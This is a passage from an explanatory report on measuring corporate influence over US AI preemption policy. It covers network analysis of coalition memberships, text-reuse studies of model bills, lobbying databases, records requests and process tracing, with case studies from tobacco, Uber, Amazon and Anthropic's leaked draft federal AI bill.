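Projection also produces a huge number of ties from events with many participants. On 30 June 2025 a coalition of more than 130 organisations concerned with children's safety and consumer protection wrote to Senate leaders against a revised moratorium. With 130 signatories, the letter creates 8,385 pairs, and many of those groups may never have spoken to each other. A common correction gives each pair a weight of 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of signatories. Two groups that sign a letter with three signatories then get a tie of 0.5, while two that sign the June letter get a tie of about 0.008.

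### Published member lists

Real member lists are harder to use than the invented ones. The AI Infrastructure Coalition launched in November 2025 to promote President Trump's AI Action Plan. Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025) named 15 members. Six are energy companies (ExxonMobil, Duke Energy, Entergy, NextEra, PG&E and Pinnacle West), two run data centres (QTS and Digital Realty), and the rest are Google, Meta, Microsoft, Cisco, Corning, Lumen and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

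The Data Center Coalition represents companies that own or use data centres. Its web page, *Members*, shows most of them as logos, so a program that reads only the text would find two names, Applied Digital and Montera Infrastructure. Panettieri (2025), in *Data Center Providers, Cloud MSPs Push U.S. Treasury for Renewable Energy Policy*, adds Amazon Web Services, Google, Meta and Microsoft, and Tanglis and O'Grady add OpenAI and Anthropic. These eight names are certainly not the full list.

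INCOMPAS (2025) named six participants in its AI Competition Center, the part of the association that works on AI policy. They were Amazon Web Services, Canva, DC BLOX, General Catalyst, Granite Telecommunications and Meta.

| Pair | Known shared members | Distinct members | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Infrastructure Coalition and Data Center Coalition | Google, Meta, Microsoft | 20 | 0.15 |
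| AI Infrastructure Coalition and INCOMPAS centre | Meta | 20 | 0.05 |
| Data Center Coalition and INCOMPAS centre | Amazon Web Services, Meta | 12 | 0.17 |

The overlap of 0.15 would change with a complete membership list, and it could fall. If the Data Center Coalition had 40 members and shared 5 of them with the AI Infrastructure Coalition, the overlap would be 0.10, because the total would have grown faster than the number shared. The share of the AI Infrastructure Coalition's members known to belong to both groups is a safer figure, since it is now 3 in 15 and can only rise as more names are found. The six energy companies would not normally qualify as data-centre owners or users, so the true number of shared members is probably between 3 and 9. Tanglis and O'Grady wrote that the two groups have many members in common.

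These ties are also weak evidence of members' positions on preemption. Both coalitions exist to get data centres built. *When a big-time politician walks into a local zoning battle* (Plautz and Snider, 2025) describes the AI Infrastructure Coalition, co-chaired by former members of Congress, as part of a push that had already annoyed local officials who must approve projects. OpenAI and Anthropic both belong to the Data Center Coalition, although OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI bills and Anthropic's chief executive opposed the moratorium. The coalition attaches a note to its testimony that its statements do not necessarily reflect each member's views.

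Member lists are more useful for counting the separate interests behind a list of supporters. Three of the six participants in the INCOMPAS centre (DC BLOX, General Catalyst and Meta) are on the committee's list under their own names, while INCOMPAS itself is not, despite its prominence in the lobbying. Andreessen Horowitz is also listed, as is the American Innovators Network, a coalition it belongs to. The 41 entries therefore represent fewer than 41 separate interests. The count can also understate the number of supporters, because one entry covers "nearly 200" state and local chambers of commerce.

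### Centrality and communities

Centrality measures rank the members of a network by their position in it. Degree is the number of ties a member has. Betweenness is how often a member lies on the shortest route between two others. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) applied such measures to the goals and policy tools in governments' AI strategies. It also used eigenvector centrality, which gives more weight to ties to well-connected members.

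In the invented example, suppose a researcher links every two companies that share a trade group.

| Company | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| D | 6 | 8⅓ |
| B and C | 4 each | ⅓ each |
| A and E | 3 each | 0 |
| F and G | 2 each | 0 |

F and G can reach A, B, C and E only through D, so D gets one point for each of those eight pairs. A and E have no group in common, but B, C and D all link them, so those three get a third of a point each. D's betweenness is therefore 25 times as high as B's, although D has only 1.5 times as many ties.

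Betweenness can depend on a single membership. If D kept its membership in Z secret, F and G would look cut off from everyone else, and D's score would fall to ⅓, the same as B's. Secret memberships would distort the analysis most in the cases that interest an investigator, where one company connects otherwise unconnected groups.

Community detection divides a network into clusters with many ties inside them and few between them. A common score for a division is modularity:

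*Q* = sum over clusters of [ *L* / *m* − (*d* / 2*m*)² ]

Here *m* is the number of ties in the whole network, *L* is the number inside the cluster, and *d* is the total degree of its members. The squared term is the share of ties expected inside the cluster if companies formed ties at random. The example has 12 ties. The score is 0.11 if D is clustered with A, B, C and E, and 0.15 if D is clustered with F and G. A program that maximises modularity would therefore place D with Z's members, even though D also belongs to X and Y. Large technology companies, which belong to many associations, are the most likely to end up in a misleading cluster.

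### Comparing ties with chance

An overlap of 0.60 may be no higher than expected by chance for groups of that size. A permutation test checks this by shuffling the memberships many times, while keeping each group's size and each company's number of memberships the same, and counting how often the shuffled overlap is at least as large as the real one. Keeping the company totals fixed matters because a firm like Meta joins many groups, which creates ties between them even without coordination.

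The invented network is small enough to list all 80 possible arrangements. X and Y share three members in 12 of them, so an overlap as large as the actual one would occur by chance 15 per cent of the time. A network of three groups and 11 memberships is therefore too small to show that X and Y have a special relationship.

With real data, the result can depend on which organisations the researcher treats as possible members. Later in 2025, Cruz proposed an AI framework and the SANDBOX Act, a bill to let AI companies seek waivers from federal rules. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* has 25 names, 12 of which were also on the June list of moratorium supporters. A program that matched only identical names would find 10 of those 12, because the venture capital firm is "A16z" on one list and "Andreessen Horowitz" on the other, and another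 organisation's name includes an abbreviation only on the later list.

If two lists of 41 and 25 names were random draws from a pool of *N* organisations, the expected overlap would be 41 × 25 / *N*. More than 1,000 clients reported lobbying on AI in 2025. With a pool of 1,000, the expected overlap is about 1, far below the actual 12. But a Republican committee chairman looking for supporters probably turns to a much smaller circle of business and free-market groups. With a pool of 100, the expected overlap is about 10. The overlap is therefore good evidence that Cruz's allies come from one circle, but very weak evidence that they made a joint plan.

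### Whose text the states copy

Networks can link laws as well as organisations. *Interest Group Influence in Policy Diffusion Networks* (Garrett and Jansa, 2015) examines whether states copy each other's laws or interest groups' model bills. Most earlier studies of policy diffusion, the spread of a policy from one government to others, looked only at whether and when each state adopted a policy, so they could not account for an interest group that supplied the text.

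Jansa and Garrett collected state laws limiting insurance coverage for abortion, for which the anti-abortion group Americans United for Life had written a model bill, and state laws on self-defence, for which ALEC had a template. They scored every pair of texts by cosine similarity, then linked each state's law to the text it most resembled, whether from another state or from the interest group. On both subjects, the interest group was the most central member of the network. The highest score they describe in their own summary is 0.948, between Oklahoma's self-defence law and ALEC's template.

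The result is persuasive for those two subjects, but the method is biased toward finding a single source. It links every law to its closest text, even if none is very close. When two texts are nearly identical, tiny differences determine which is identified as the source. ALEC wrote its self-defence template after Florida's law, so a state that worked from Florida's statute might score 0.94 with Florida and 0.95 with ALEC, and the network would show only ALEC. Garrett and Jansa also chose subjects they knew had model bills, so their finding does not extend to most subjects, where there may be no template to copy.

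LaCombe, Audero and Spicka (2025), in *Model Legislation and the Diffusion of LGBTQ Policies*, applied similar methods to bans on gender-affirming care for minors and bans on conversion therapy. They found extensive borrowing from both interest groups and other states. Interest groups were more central to the spread of the care bans than of the conversion therapy bans. States borrowed more from others with similar party control, ideology and legislative resources.

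Their results also depend heavily on small choices of method. By one measure, which counts how few steps separate a text from the others, one group's template displaced Arkansas's law as the most central text on care bans. When the researchers placed Arkansas's law before the template, it kept first place. By a simpler count of how many laws followed directly from each text, both templates on care bans ranked only in the middle. A study of AI laws would have the same difficulty placing the Workday template in order, because it existed privately before anyone published it and so has no certain date.

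Another approach uses the order in which states adopt policies rather than the text. Bruce Desmarais, Jeffrey Harden and Frederick Boehmke, whose work Linder and colleagues describe, inferred a network of ties between states from adoptions in more than 100 policy areas. The algorithm draws a link from one state to another when the second repeatedly adopts policies soon after the first on unrelated subjects, since a single instance might be a coincidence. Linder and colleagues checked their alignment scores against these links.

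This method cannot show a trade group's role, because trade groups do not adopt laws. If an association persuaded California's legislature to pass bills on several subjects, and Oregon's to pass the same bills a year later, the algorithm would record that Oregon follows California. The method also needs a long history of adoptions, and states have been passing AI laws in large numbers for only a few years. At best, a researcher could use the network inferred from older laws as a baseline. If an AI provision spread between states that rarely follow each other, that would be a reason to look for an organisation active in both.

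### Lobbying networks in Congress

No public record lists which members of Congress a group lobbied. *Mapping Political Communities* (2020), by In Song Kim (who created the LobbyView database) and Dmitriy Kunisky, instead ties each politician who sponsored a bill in the 2013–14 Congress to every interest group that reported lobbying on it. The ties are drawn from more than two million descriptions of lobbying activity. A group that lobbied on six of a senator's bills has six ties to that senator.

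They then estimated which communities produced the ties. Unlike the modularity example above, their model lets a group or politician belong to several communities at once. The expected number of ties between a group and a politician is the sum, over all communities, of

(ties in the community) × (group's share of them) × (politician's share of them)

In an invented telecommunications community with 1,000 ties, a cable company accounts for 5 per cent and a committee chair for 10 per cent. The expected number of ties between them under the model is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5. If their small roles in a tax community added one more expected tie, the total would be six, with most of the relationship attributed to telecommunications. The communities Kim and Kunisky found in the real data ranged from narrow ones, built around an industry and the committee that oversees it, to broad ones covering many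 policy areas.

A tie in this network means that a group lobbied on a politician's bill, whether for or against it. A company that opposed the FRONTIER Act would be tied to the bill's sponsors as strongly as one that helped with it. Ties are even less informative for must-pass legislation, because everyone who lobbied on any part of the 2025 budget bill would be tied to its sponsor.

*Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), a newer project, might help to separate allies from opponents. It used AI to infer groups' positions on bills from their lobbying reports. This can work well only where filers volunteer a position or where a group behaves as similar groups do. Such a method could easily misjudge Anthropic, which opposed the moratorium in 2025 while most large AI companies that spoke about it were in favor.

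Bacik, Ondras and colleagues (2025) give the largest picture of the whole lobbying system in *Measuring the dynamical evolution of the United States lobbying network*, using more than 1.6 million reports from LobbyView. Their network for 2017 connects 10,694 clients to 4,405 firms and in-house lobbying offices, then to 11,543 lobbyists, and finally to agencies and members of Congress. They had to infer the ties to members of Congress from lobbyists' past jobs. By that measure, about 80 per cent of senators and 60 per cent of representatives have at least one former employee working as a lobbyist. Lobbyists can also know members they never worked for, and this measure misses those ties.

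The study gives a good reason to be cautious about networks based on shared lobbyists. A lobbying firm's chance of winning a new client is proportional to the number it already has, so a firm with 40 clients is twice as likely to attract the next one as a firm with 20. About 20 per cent of firms earn 80 per cent of the income. If a researcher links clients that share a firm, one firm with 40 clients creates 780 ties, and the network will mostly show which firms are popular. Sharing an individual lobbyist is somewhat better evidence of a real connection, especially if that lobbyist has few clients.

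Bacik and colleagues also examined a single bill, the Stop Online Piracy Act of 2011, which set film and music companies against internet companies. For the 67 publicly traded firms that lobbied on it in the last quarter of that year, they estimated how likely each type of firm was to use its own staff or outside firms, to approach the White House, and to use lobbyists with ties to one party or both. A researcher could do the same for preemption after identifying clients from the written descriptions in lobbying reports. This would show which routes companies took but miss those that left the lobbying to their trade associations, a gap that adding association member lists would partly fill.

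### Maps of AI lobbying

Journalists and advocates have begun to map the groups involved in the AI debate. Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) accompanies an interactive map of the companies, lobbying firms and others trying to shape AI policy. In June 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, published a map of the data-centre industry with help from LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people and organisations. The AI Now map covers private equity owners, developers, utilities and trade associations.

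Maps of ties between organisations are useful for finding connections to investigate. They don't show whether those connections are unusual, because the people who draw them include ties that seem relevant, and readers can't tell how many similar ties exist elsewhere. A map of almost any large industry would show companies with common investors, lobbyists and trade groups. No published study seems to have applied centrality measures or permutation tests to the organisations on either side of the debate over federal preemption of state AI laws.

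Grants are the obvious data for AI-safety groups. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending on AI safety at about $400 million over 226 grants, and Longview Philanthropy's at about $60 million. If each of Coefficient Giving's grants went to a different organisation, projecting the network would link every recipient to every other, creating 25,425 ties from a single funder. Some money also passes through intermediaries, so the same dollars can appear under two funders.

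Sharing a funder ties organisations more closely than signing the same letter, because a funder can stop paying. Shared funding can also explain why certain organisations exist or why a subject gets so much attention, but it does not show that the funder sets each group's position. Remco Zwetsloot, who runs the Horizon fellowship programme, said in 2023 that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or steer fellows to particular offices. A stronger test would compare the positions that Coefficient Giving's grantees took on preemption with those of similar groups it does not fund, and check whether any group's position changed after its grant. The same test would work for trade groups that gain or lose a large member.

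Shared text can supply ties where member lists and grant records are missing. A researcher could use text matching on letters and comments from many groups and link those that submitted the same distinctive passage. This would be better evidence of contact than a common member, because someone must have passed the wording on, unless both groups copied a public document. It would also link organisations that conceal their backers, which member lists can't connect to anyone. OPB's *Pro-data center industry group behind ad campaign in Oregon, six other states* (2026) describes state-level campaigns of this kind, such as North Carolina Connects, which spent nearly $370,000 on more than 740 television advertisements in a month.

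### Central groups and powerful groups

Some evidence suggests that a group's connections matter in Congress. Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig (2019), in *Cue-Taking in Congress*, studied "Dear Colleague" letters, which members send each other to win support for a bill and which often mention interest group endorsements. Endorsements from well-connected groups helped a bill gain cosponsors early on, when members knew little about it, but counted for less as the bill progressed. This suggests that the Chamber of Commerce's backing would help a new and obscure proposal more than a moratorium that governors and attorneys general were attacking in public.

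Standard centrality scores are also only a rough guide to who influences outcomes. *A Network-Based Measure of Cosponsorship Influence on Bill Passing* (2024) compared them with a measure designed to capture how House members affect one another's support for bills, and found that the new measure was a better indicator of which bills passed. Degree and betweenness measure members' connections, but a well-connected member may not change how others vote.

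Ideological closeness is also an unreliable guide to a group's position. The Cato Institute and the American Enterprise Institute were on the June 2025 list of moratorium supporters, while the Heritage Foundation, another conservative think tank, opposed the moratorium. The list also included the Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, TechNet and NetChoice, which would rank high in almost any network of American business groups. Days later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

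## Leaked drafts, records requests and interviews

Emails between lobbyists and officials, dated drafts, companies' internal papers and interviews with the negotiators can show directly who wrote a clause, who asked for it and why, information that member lists and lobbying reports do not provide.

### Process tracing

Political scientists use process tracing to judge what a few documents prove. The researcher lists each step that a claim requires, works out what evidence that step should have left, and looks for it. For example, if a company supplied a clause in a state law, the company must have had the wording before the bill's sponsor did, someone must have passed it on, and the sponsor or an aide must have put it in the bill. The researcher then does the same for rival explanations, such as that the sponsor took the clause from another state.

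The value of a trace depends on how likely it would be if the claim were false:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance if it is false)

The invented figures below are for a claim that starts at even odds, or 50 per cent.

| Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Probability if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company met the sponsor before the bill appeared | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
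| An earlier email contains the exact clause | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |
| The legislature refuses to release its emails | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

A meeting between a company and a bill's sponsor is weak evidence that the company helped write the bill, because companies also meet the sponsors of many bills they had no part in writing. A lack of any contact would almost rule that out. An email sending the sponsor draft text would nearly prove it, but failing to find one means little because such emails rarely turn up. A legislature's refusal to release records is not evidence of influence if it always refuses.

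Investigators have to guess these percentages, and critics can dispute them. Estimating them is still useful because it makes investigators consider how often the same evidence would appear without industry influence.

### Records requests and their exemptions

Under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) of 1966, anyone can request records from executive agencies, including the FTC, the Commerce Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which worked on the AI Action Plan. The Act doesn't cover Congress, so nobody can use it to obtain a House committee's emails about the moratorium. It also doesn't cover the president's closest advisers. Their papers come under the Presidential Records Act, and the public can start requesting them five years after a president leaves office.

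Agencies often withhold drafts under an exemption for internal deliberations. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001), the Supreme Court held that this exemption did not protect papers that Native American tribes had sent to a federal agency to argue for their own interests. By the same reasoning, a company's email asking the FTC to preempt a state law should usually be open to the public, though the agency could black out confidential business information. Agencies have 20 working days to answer a request but often take months or years.

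State legislatures tend to exempt their own records from disclosure. Lawmakers in California and Virginia can withhold their correspondence, and California also exempts letters to and from the governor's office. New York's law covers the governor, so a request for messages between Governor Hochul's staff and outside groups about the RAISE Act would be more likely to succeed. If a senator's aide copied a state agency on a protected email, a requester may be able to get the agency's copy.

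Released records more often show that companies had access to officials than that they drafted legislation. *Google Paid to Fete Key Lawmakers at a Secret Summit* (Jacobin, 2025) describes how The Lever, an investigative news outlet, used public records to reconstruct a three-day summit that Google held for state lawmakers in October 2025, with hotel rooms costing up to $500 a night and a party at Wrigley Field. Moore and Shaw (2025), in *Dem Governors Gathered With AI Lobbyists Ahead of Trump Preemption EO*, used a leaked guest list to show that OpenAI and Meta had sent lobbyists to the Democratic Governors Association's annual meeting in Phoenix, days before Trump signed his order on state AI laws. These records, like the travel forms for the congressional aides' Austin trip, show who attended but not what anyone asked for.

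### File metadata and interviews

A requester should ask for attachments in their original format, because a converted copy may lose its metadata, the hidden record of when somebody created a file and under which user name. In 2004 Wired examined a Word file of a letter about file-sharing software that California's attorney general, Bill Lockyer, was circulating to other state attorneys general. The metadata pointed to a senior vice-president of the Motion Picture Association of America but couldn't show whether he had written the letter or only reviewed it. A name in the author field may also come from an old template, and anyone can change it.

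Asking a bill's sponsor is often the quickest way to learn where the bill came from. In the National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* (2022), the reporter Kristian Hernández recommended asking whether an interest group helped draft the bill, in person if necessary, because some lawmakers and lobbyists avoid leaving a paper trail. He also suggested searching committee testimony for phrases that match the bill, which can be done by keyword in Illinois, Maine and Nevada.

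Lobbyists may overstate their influence to get credit from their employers, and politicians may understate it to appear independent. An account that goes against the speaker's interest is therefore stronger evidence than one that serves it. For example, the sponsors who admitted using Workday's draft had little to gain by saying so.

### Tobacco companies' papers

The model for this kind of work is research on the tobacco industry. In their 1998 settlement with 46 states, the largest American cigarette companies agreed to put internal papers from lawsuits online. The University of California, San Francisco, now hosts an archive of more than 14 million documents.

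Tobacco companies' internal documents include plans for state laws that would stop cities from restricting smoking. In public, the industry said such laws would give businesses the uniform rules they needed. But in a 1994 draft presentation for colleagues, Philip Morris executive Tina Walls wrote that preemption would "shift the battle away from the community level back to the state legislatures", where the company was stronger. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, gave the same explanation in a 1995 interview with the Journal of the American Medical Association, saying the industry could never win at the local level.

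Two independent sources thus supported the same account of the motive. The tobacco archive is also less selective than a leak because lawsuits forced the companies to hand over millions of papers, though they could still withhold communications with their lawyers. No comparable archive exists for AI companies. The tobacco papers show that a researcher can't tell from public statements alone whether an industry's calls for uniformity are a pretext, but they aren't evidence that other industries' calls are pretexts.

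### Ride-hailing companies and city rules

Uber and Lyft conducted much of their campaign against city regulation publicly. In May 2016 voters in Austin, Texas, kept a rule requiring fingerprint checks for drivers, although the companies had spent more than $8 million on the referendum. Both companies then stopped service in the city. They returned a year later, after Texas enacted House Bill 100, which put ride-hailing under state control without a fingerprint requirement. Uber had argued that its own background checks worked and that fingerprint databases unfairly excluded people who had been arrested but never convicted.

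Public records document most of the steps in this case. The companies had a motive, registered lobbyists in Austin, got the law they wanted and resumed business. But Governor Greg Abbott and many Republican legislators already wanted to curb local regulation of all kinds, and they might have overridden Austin anyway. The companies' campaign was national. By 2018, 41 states had overridden at least some local authority over ride-hailing, according to *Uber State Interference*, a report by two workers' advocacy groups, the National Employment Law Project and the Partnership for Working Families.

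The largest leak from the industry does little to fill the gaps. In July 2022 the Guardian and other newspapers began publishing stories from the Uber Files, more than 124,000 internal documents from 2013 to 2017 supplied by Mark MacGann, who had led Uber's lobbying in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Uber said it would not make excuses for past behaviour that was out of line with its present values. The files cover lobbying in France and the Netherlands in detail but contain little about lobbying in American state capitals, because MacGann did not work there.

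### Amazon and state privacy laws

In November 2021 Reuters reported, based on internal Amazon documents, that the company had killed or weakened privacy protections in more than three dozen bills in 25 states. Staff had recorded many of these as successes. In one document they noted that a 2017 Washington State law on biometric data, such as face scans and voice recordings, would have "little, if any" effect on Amazon's practices, after the company won a series of exemptions and amendments.

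Virginia had enacted a general privacy law that March. Reuters reported that Amazon had drafted the bill and increased its political donations in the state tenfold over four years. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, so individuals cannot sue under it. By April 2021, the technology news site The Markup had found bills in 14 states that followed the same framework or a weaker one.

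Amazon replied that the Reuters story drew the wrong conclusions from early, incomplete drafts. It said that it protected customers' privacy, preferred a federal law and had opposed badly written state bills. Internal boasts should be treated with some caution, because staff who report their successes to managers have a reason to claim credit for a bill's failure, much as ALEC's staff had reason to inflate their scorecard. The Washington document is harder to dismiss, because Amazon's executives needed an accurate account of what the law would require of the company.

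Even the claim that Amazon drafted Virginia's bill needs qualification. Much of the wording resembles the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Microsoft had supported and Washington's legislature had repeatedly failed to pass, and some terms come from the GDPR. Text matching would therefore trace the language to Washington State and the EU, while the documents trace the bill's arrival in Virginia to Amazon. Both can be right if Amazon adapted an existing text and found a sponsor for it.

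Amazon's law also spread through people with no obligation to Amazon. James Maroney, the Connecticut state senator behind the multistate working group on AI, had earlier sponsored a related privacy law, which other states copied with the group's help, The Record reported.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill. Three people with knowledge of the effort had told Politico that Anthropic's representatives were quietly pitching the draft on Capitol Hill, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026).

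Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, tried to authenticate a copy of the draft bill that a privacy specialist had posted on LinkedIn. Each of its 37 pages had a header marking it privileged and confidential, with the note "Last edited 9/29/26". The text never mentioned Anthropic and listed no sponsor or bill number. The findings section was empty, and the drafters had left three possible titles in brackets. Rijo could date the LinkedIn post to the minute from its identifier but could not establish who had written the bill, so he treated the draft as unverified.

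Anthropic had already acknowledged writing the draft bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, wrote that policymakers had wanted to see what the company's published policy framework would look like as a bill, so his team drafted one and shared it with a small number of congressional offices. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the statement at length.

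The draft would have displaced state rules on AI developers' safety disclosures, incident reports and outside evaluations. Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that these rules include the core of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. State laws on child safety, privacy and civil rights would have survived. The draft resembled the FRONTIER Act in these respects, but it would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

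In return, outside evaluators would have assessed the most powerful models every 180 days. The Commerce Department could have asked a federal court to suspend a model, initially for 45 days, if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The rules would have covered more models than California's because their threshold, 10^25 computing operations in training, was a tenth of California's.

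Safety advocates objected mainly that the federal side of the bargain was too weak. The draft did not require evaluators to be licensed, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that they would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the court would have to weigh the harm of blocking a model but not the harm of leaving it available. Hashim considered the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape their developers' control and automated AI research.

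Anthropic's account of the document changed as the criticism grew. A spokesperson first told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Cimino then conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. He promised a new version in which states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said Anthropic supported preemption only in exchange for a very strong federal standard.

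On 7 December Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the team had gone beyond its task by producing a complete document with overly broad preemption language (summarized in EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026)). He said he had never read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill.

The blanks and brackets fit Amodei's description. But he and Cimino both spoke after a backlash, when they had reason to play the draft down, so evidence from before the leak should carry more weight. By late September, Anthropic was giving congressional offices a 37-page text with a broad preemption clause. That is strong evidence of what its policy staff were prepared to offer Congress, but much weaker evidence of what the company would have insisted on.

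The draft isn't evidence that Anthropic changed federal law, or even a federal bill. No member of Congress has introduced it. Obernolte and Trahan released the FRONTIER Act about two months before the draft's last edit, so where the two texts agree, Anthropic may have followed Congress or both may have followed the state laws. The offices' request for bill text also fits the view of lobbying as free labour for legislators. A researcher could compare the draft with any bill introduced in 2027, paying most attention to unusual details such as the 45-day suspension.

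Leaks also distort comparisons between companies. No similar draft from OpenAI, Google, Meta or a union seems to have become public, which might mean they wrote none or the recipients didn't share them. Politico's sources were anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether they opposed preemption, worked for a rival or thought the public should know. Their motives probably affected which text came out and when, but don't make the text any less authentic.

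### SB 1047 and the refused request on SB 53

Anthropic's part in SB 1047, the California bill that preceded SB 53, is much easier to trace. In July 2024 the company published a letter asking for amendments that would, among other things, drop a proposed state agency and limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. In August the bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, accepted amendments that largely did both, and he said they addressed Anthropic's core concerns. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

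According to *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, Amodei has since written that he got involved because a veto seemed almost certain unless at least one large AI company supported the bill or stayed neutral. The article reports that he drafted several alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of the letter and called the governor. Critics online asked why the head of a private company should be designing laws, and some suspected that he wanted to hold back open-source competitors.

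| Step | SB 1047, 2024 | Late changes to SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic's federal draft, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company wanted particular wording | Published letter | Lobbyists complained about early versions; any wording they proposed is secret | The draft itself |
| The request reached a lawmaker | Yes, and the sponsor acknowledged it | Complaints reached the sponsor; emails withheld | Yes, by the company's account |
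| The bill changed afterwards | Yes | Yes | No |
| The law changed | No, because of the veto | Yes | No |

The San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener for documents about his contacts with industry representatives in late summer 2025, when he was writing the final text of SB 53. He did not respond, and officials in the Legislature declined to release the documents. California's Legislative Open Records Act allows this because it exempts lawmakers' correspondence. The newspaper therefore could not show which company asked for which change, or whether Wiener made some changes on his own to avoid a second veto. Emails that would settle these questions do not seem to have been released since.

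Interviews filled some of the gaps left by the records request. In May 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, described to Politico a strategy he called "reverse federalism." With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI would persuade large states to pass matching laws, creating a national standard without a federal statute. *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) reported that California and New York had adopted rules that largely reflected the company's preferences after substantial input from its lobbyists. Lehane said the plan followed the industry's success with state privacy laws.

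The interview is strong evidence of Lehane's intent, because he was describing his own plan, but weaker evidence that the plan succeeded. Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, denied that any one stakeholder engineered the governor's decisions, according to a copy of the article posted by Encode (2026). The governor's office would be expected to deny this whether or not it was true, just as a lobbyist would be expected to claim credit. In Illinois, two companies made competing claims about the state's frontier AI bill. OpenAI endorsed it as a copy of the California and New York model, while Amodei wrote that Anthropic had played a key part in giving Illinois the strongest such law in the country.

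Politicians who lost an argument can be more useful witnesses. Andrew Gounardes, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Senate, told the San Francisco Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" while negotiating the final text. He knew from the negotiations what the governor's office had demanded, but he could only infer why.

State chatbot bills are a newer test case. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported in September that the technology industry had contributed heavily to many of them, and that some of those already enacted exempt most of the popular chatbots. If industry wrote the exemptions, its representatives would be expected to support them. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found mixed evidence on the bills' narrow definitions of when a company must treat a user as a child. Safety advocates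 consider these definitions a loophole, yet the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, has objected to them on other grounds. The trade group may want still weaker rules, its members may disagree, or the wording may have come from legislators. Only the drafts exchanged between companies and sponsors could show which explanation is right.

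## Putting the evidence together on AI preemption

Leaked drafts settle few cases, so most claims about influence over preemption must rest on a combination of weaker kinds of evidence. The political scientist Amy McKay combined evidence this way in studying the Affordable Care Act. She used plagiarism-detection software and other methods to compare the written requests of 866 groups with 564 amendments that senators offered in committee, then linked the matches to donations and fundraising events, according to the University of Exeter's *New research shows "stunning influence" of health lobbyists over US politicians*. In *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators*, McKay found that lobbyists who hosted fundraisers for committee members were four times as likely as others to have their requests introduced as amendments.

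Lobbyists may choose to raise money for senators who already plan to help them. McKay controlled for ideological agreement between group and senator, but no statistical control can capture everything a lobbyist knows about a senator's plans. Most of the wording linked to money also never got into the bill, so her findings are better evidence of influence over amendments than over the law. A study of AI preemption could use the same sources and add comparison cases to account for how lobbyists choose senators.

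### The claim and its rivals

Before looking at any matches, the researcher should write down a claim specific enough that evidence could show it to be false, such as "The definition in this clause came from a draft that a company or trade group wrote." Almost any evidence would fit a broader claim like "Industry influenced the bill." The claim should concern a single clause because one definition can decide whom a whole law covers.

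The researcher should also list the rival explanations in advance, along with the traces each would leave.

| Explanation | What the record should contain if it is right |
|---|---|
| Industry drafting | A company draft older than the bill, with the same odd details, and a sponsor or aide who received it |
| Copying from another state | An earlier public bill that matches more closely than the company's draft, perhaps with the other state's cross-references left in |
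| Shared advisers | The same lawyer, think tank or legislators' working group behind both texts |
| Ideological agreement | A sponsor who backed the policy before any contact, and like-minded legislators elsewhere doing the same without contact |

Ideological agreement differs from the other three explanations because it doesn't explain where the words came from. A sponsor who has wanted preemption for years can still paste in a trade group's clause. In that case industry wrote the clause, but the sponsor might have written something similar without help. A study therefore needs to determine separately who wrote the clause and whether the bill would have contained one like it anyway.

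### Dates and comparison cases

The evidence can go into one spreadsheet, with a row for each event and columns for the date, the organisation, the clause and the organisation's position on it. Texts need up to four dates, for when they were written, shared privately, published and introduced. Often only the last two are known, and the researcher should then enter a range for the others instead of a guess. Lobbying reports cover a whole quarter, so a company that reported lobbying on the moratorium in the second quarter of 2025 may have started before the House passed it on 22 May or only afterwards. Membership lists need the date on which the researcher copied them, because trade groups update their websites without keeping the old version.

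Three kinds of comparison help to show whether a match means anything.

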